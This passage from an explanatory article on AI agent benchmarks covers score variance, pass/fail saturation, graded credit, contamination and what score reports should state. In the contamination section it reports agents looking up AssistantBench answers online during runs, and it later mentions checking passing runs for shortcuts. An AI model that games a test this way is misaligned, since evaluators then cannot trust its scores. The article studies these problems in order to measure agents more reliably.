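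Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero didn't make its runs identical. Small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic still changed some words, and the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their length. Scores on a single task can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, one agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.68 across three runs of the same task from the same starting state.

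Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement. But more runs don't make up for having few tasks. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. With n tasks and r runs of each, the 95% margin of error for the average score is 1.96 × √((0.143 + 0.040/r) / n).

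| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 1 | 87 | 9.0 points |
| 87 | 5 | 435 | 8.2 points |
| 435 | 1 | 435 | 4.0 points |

For the same number of runs, adding new tasks reduces the margin of error far more than repeating the same ones. Repetition is more useful when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because much of the difference between tasks then cancels out.

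### Saturation and graded credit

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that pass/fail scoring, rather than a lack of difficulty, is often the reason the best agents score too close together to rank. Developers usually respond to such close scores by building a harder test.

In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points, and no two of them differed significantly. Each still failed about a fifth of the tasks, so there was room for improvement, but the gaps between agents were smaller than the errors in the tests. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's patches that passed the original tests, while neighbors on the leaderboard are typically less than half a point apart.

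Correcting these errors swapped 8 of 18 neighboring pairs among the top 30, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random. The order of neighboring agents is therefore mostly noise. The correction did shrink the group tied for first place from 23 agents to 5, so better tests can identify a leading group even when they can't rank its members.

Pass/fail scoring also doesn't measure how far an agent exceeds the standard. ALE-Bench (unrelated to Agents' Last Exam) consists of 40 programming contests with numerical scores, which separate the top ten models into three groups. When Dong, Zhan and Hu counted only whether a model matched the median human, all ten tied, although nearly half of all runs beat the median. Raising the standard to the contest winner separated the newest models, but 89% of the older ones then scored zero on every contest.

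Their alternative is graded credit. If the task is to speed up a program, the score is

log(agent's speedup) / log(expert's speedup)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. For example, if the expert made the program four times as fast:

| Agent's speedup | Pass/fail | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Fail | 0.5 |
| 4 times | Pass | 1.0 |
| 16 times | Pass | 2.0 |

When Dong, Zhan and Hu reran some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, three models passed a task to speed up a financial calculation on every run. Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two models' was 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's. The original test measures the running time but then discards it. Scoring the logarithm of the speedup gives equal credit for each doubling of speed, and setting a maximum score prevents one task from dominating the average.

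Most agent tasks don't compare a quantity with a threshold, however. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks do, and Dong, Zhan and Hu found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. A customer's refund, for example, is either correct or incorrect. On MLE-bench, where medals still separated the leading models, graded credit made the ranking less clear.

New tasks therefore remain necessary, and they can work well, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 showed. But scores on new tasks cannot be compared with scores on the old ones. In 57 reports that AI companies published with their flagship models, only a third of the agent results could be compared with those for the company's previous flagship.

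Agents tied on accuracy can also differ in cost. Among the tied top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the four agents with list prices had median costs per run ranging from $0.44 to $2.47. Dong, Zhan and Hu report cost separately from the score because a cheaper agent isn't necessarily more capable.

### Contamination and private tests

A model can learn a benchmark's answers during training, and some models have recited SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory. An agent can also find the answers online during a run. HAL's researchers found eight cases in which an agent looked up AssistantBench's answers, either in the published dataset or in a research paper.

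Contamination is harder to measure than the other errors. A model can learn from a published answer without being able to recite it, and outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. A partial check is to compare scores on old tasks with scores on tasks written after training ended, as in Microsoft's medical benchmark, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

Blocking the internet stops agents from looking up answers, but it also rules out tasks that require research. Keeping the tasks private protects against both looking up answers and training on the tasks. But testing a commercial model usually requires sending the private tasks to the company's servers and relying on its promise not to train on them.

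Private tests also make errors harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because the tasks it examined were public, but nobody outside Cognition can examine FrontierCode in the same way. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the data and grading code while preventing contamination, but no benchmark can fully do both.

Developers can keep some tasks private and still open a benchmark partly to outside scrutiny. ARC Prize publishes some of its games, so outsiders can see how they work. A developer can also let independent auditors inspect the private tasks, or publish old tasks once new ones have replaced them. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on equally hard private ones, contamination is a likely reason.

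### What a score report must state

Readers can interpret a score only if the report states:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the harness, including whether the agent had internet access;
- the version of the benchmark, and which tasks the testers left out;
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, the margin of error, and whether the score is an average or the best run;
- how the grader works, how often it agrees with people, and what an agent that does nothing would score;
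- how many passing runs the testers inspected for shortcuts, and how they counted the ones they found;
- the cost per task, and any limits on time or money;
- whether the tasks or answers were public before the model's training ended, and who can check them now.
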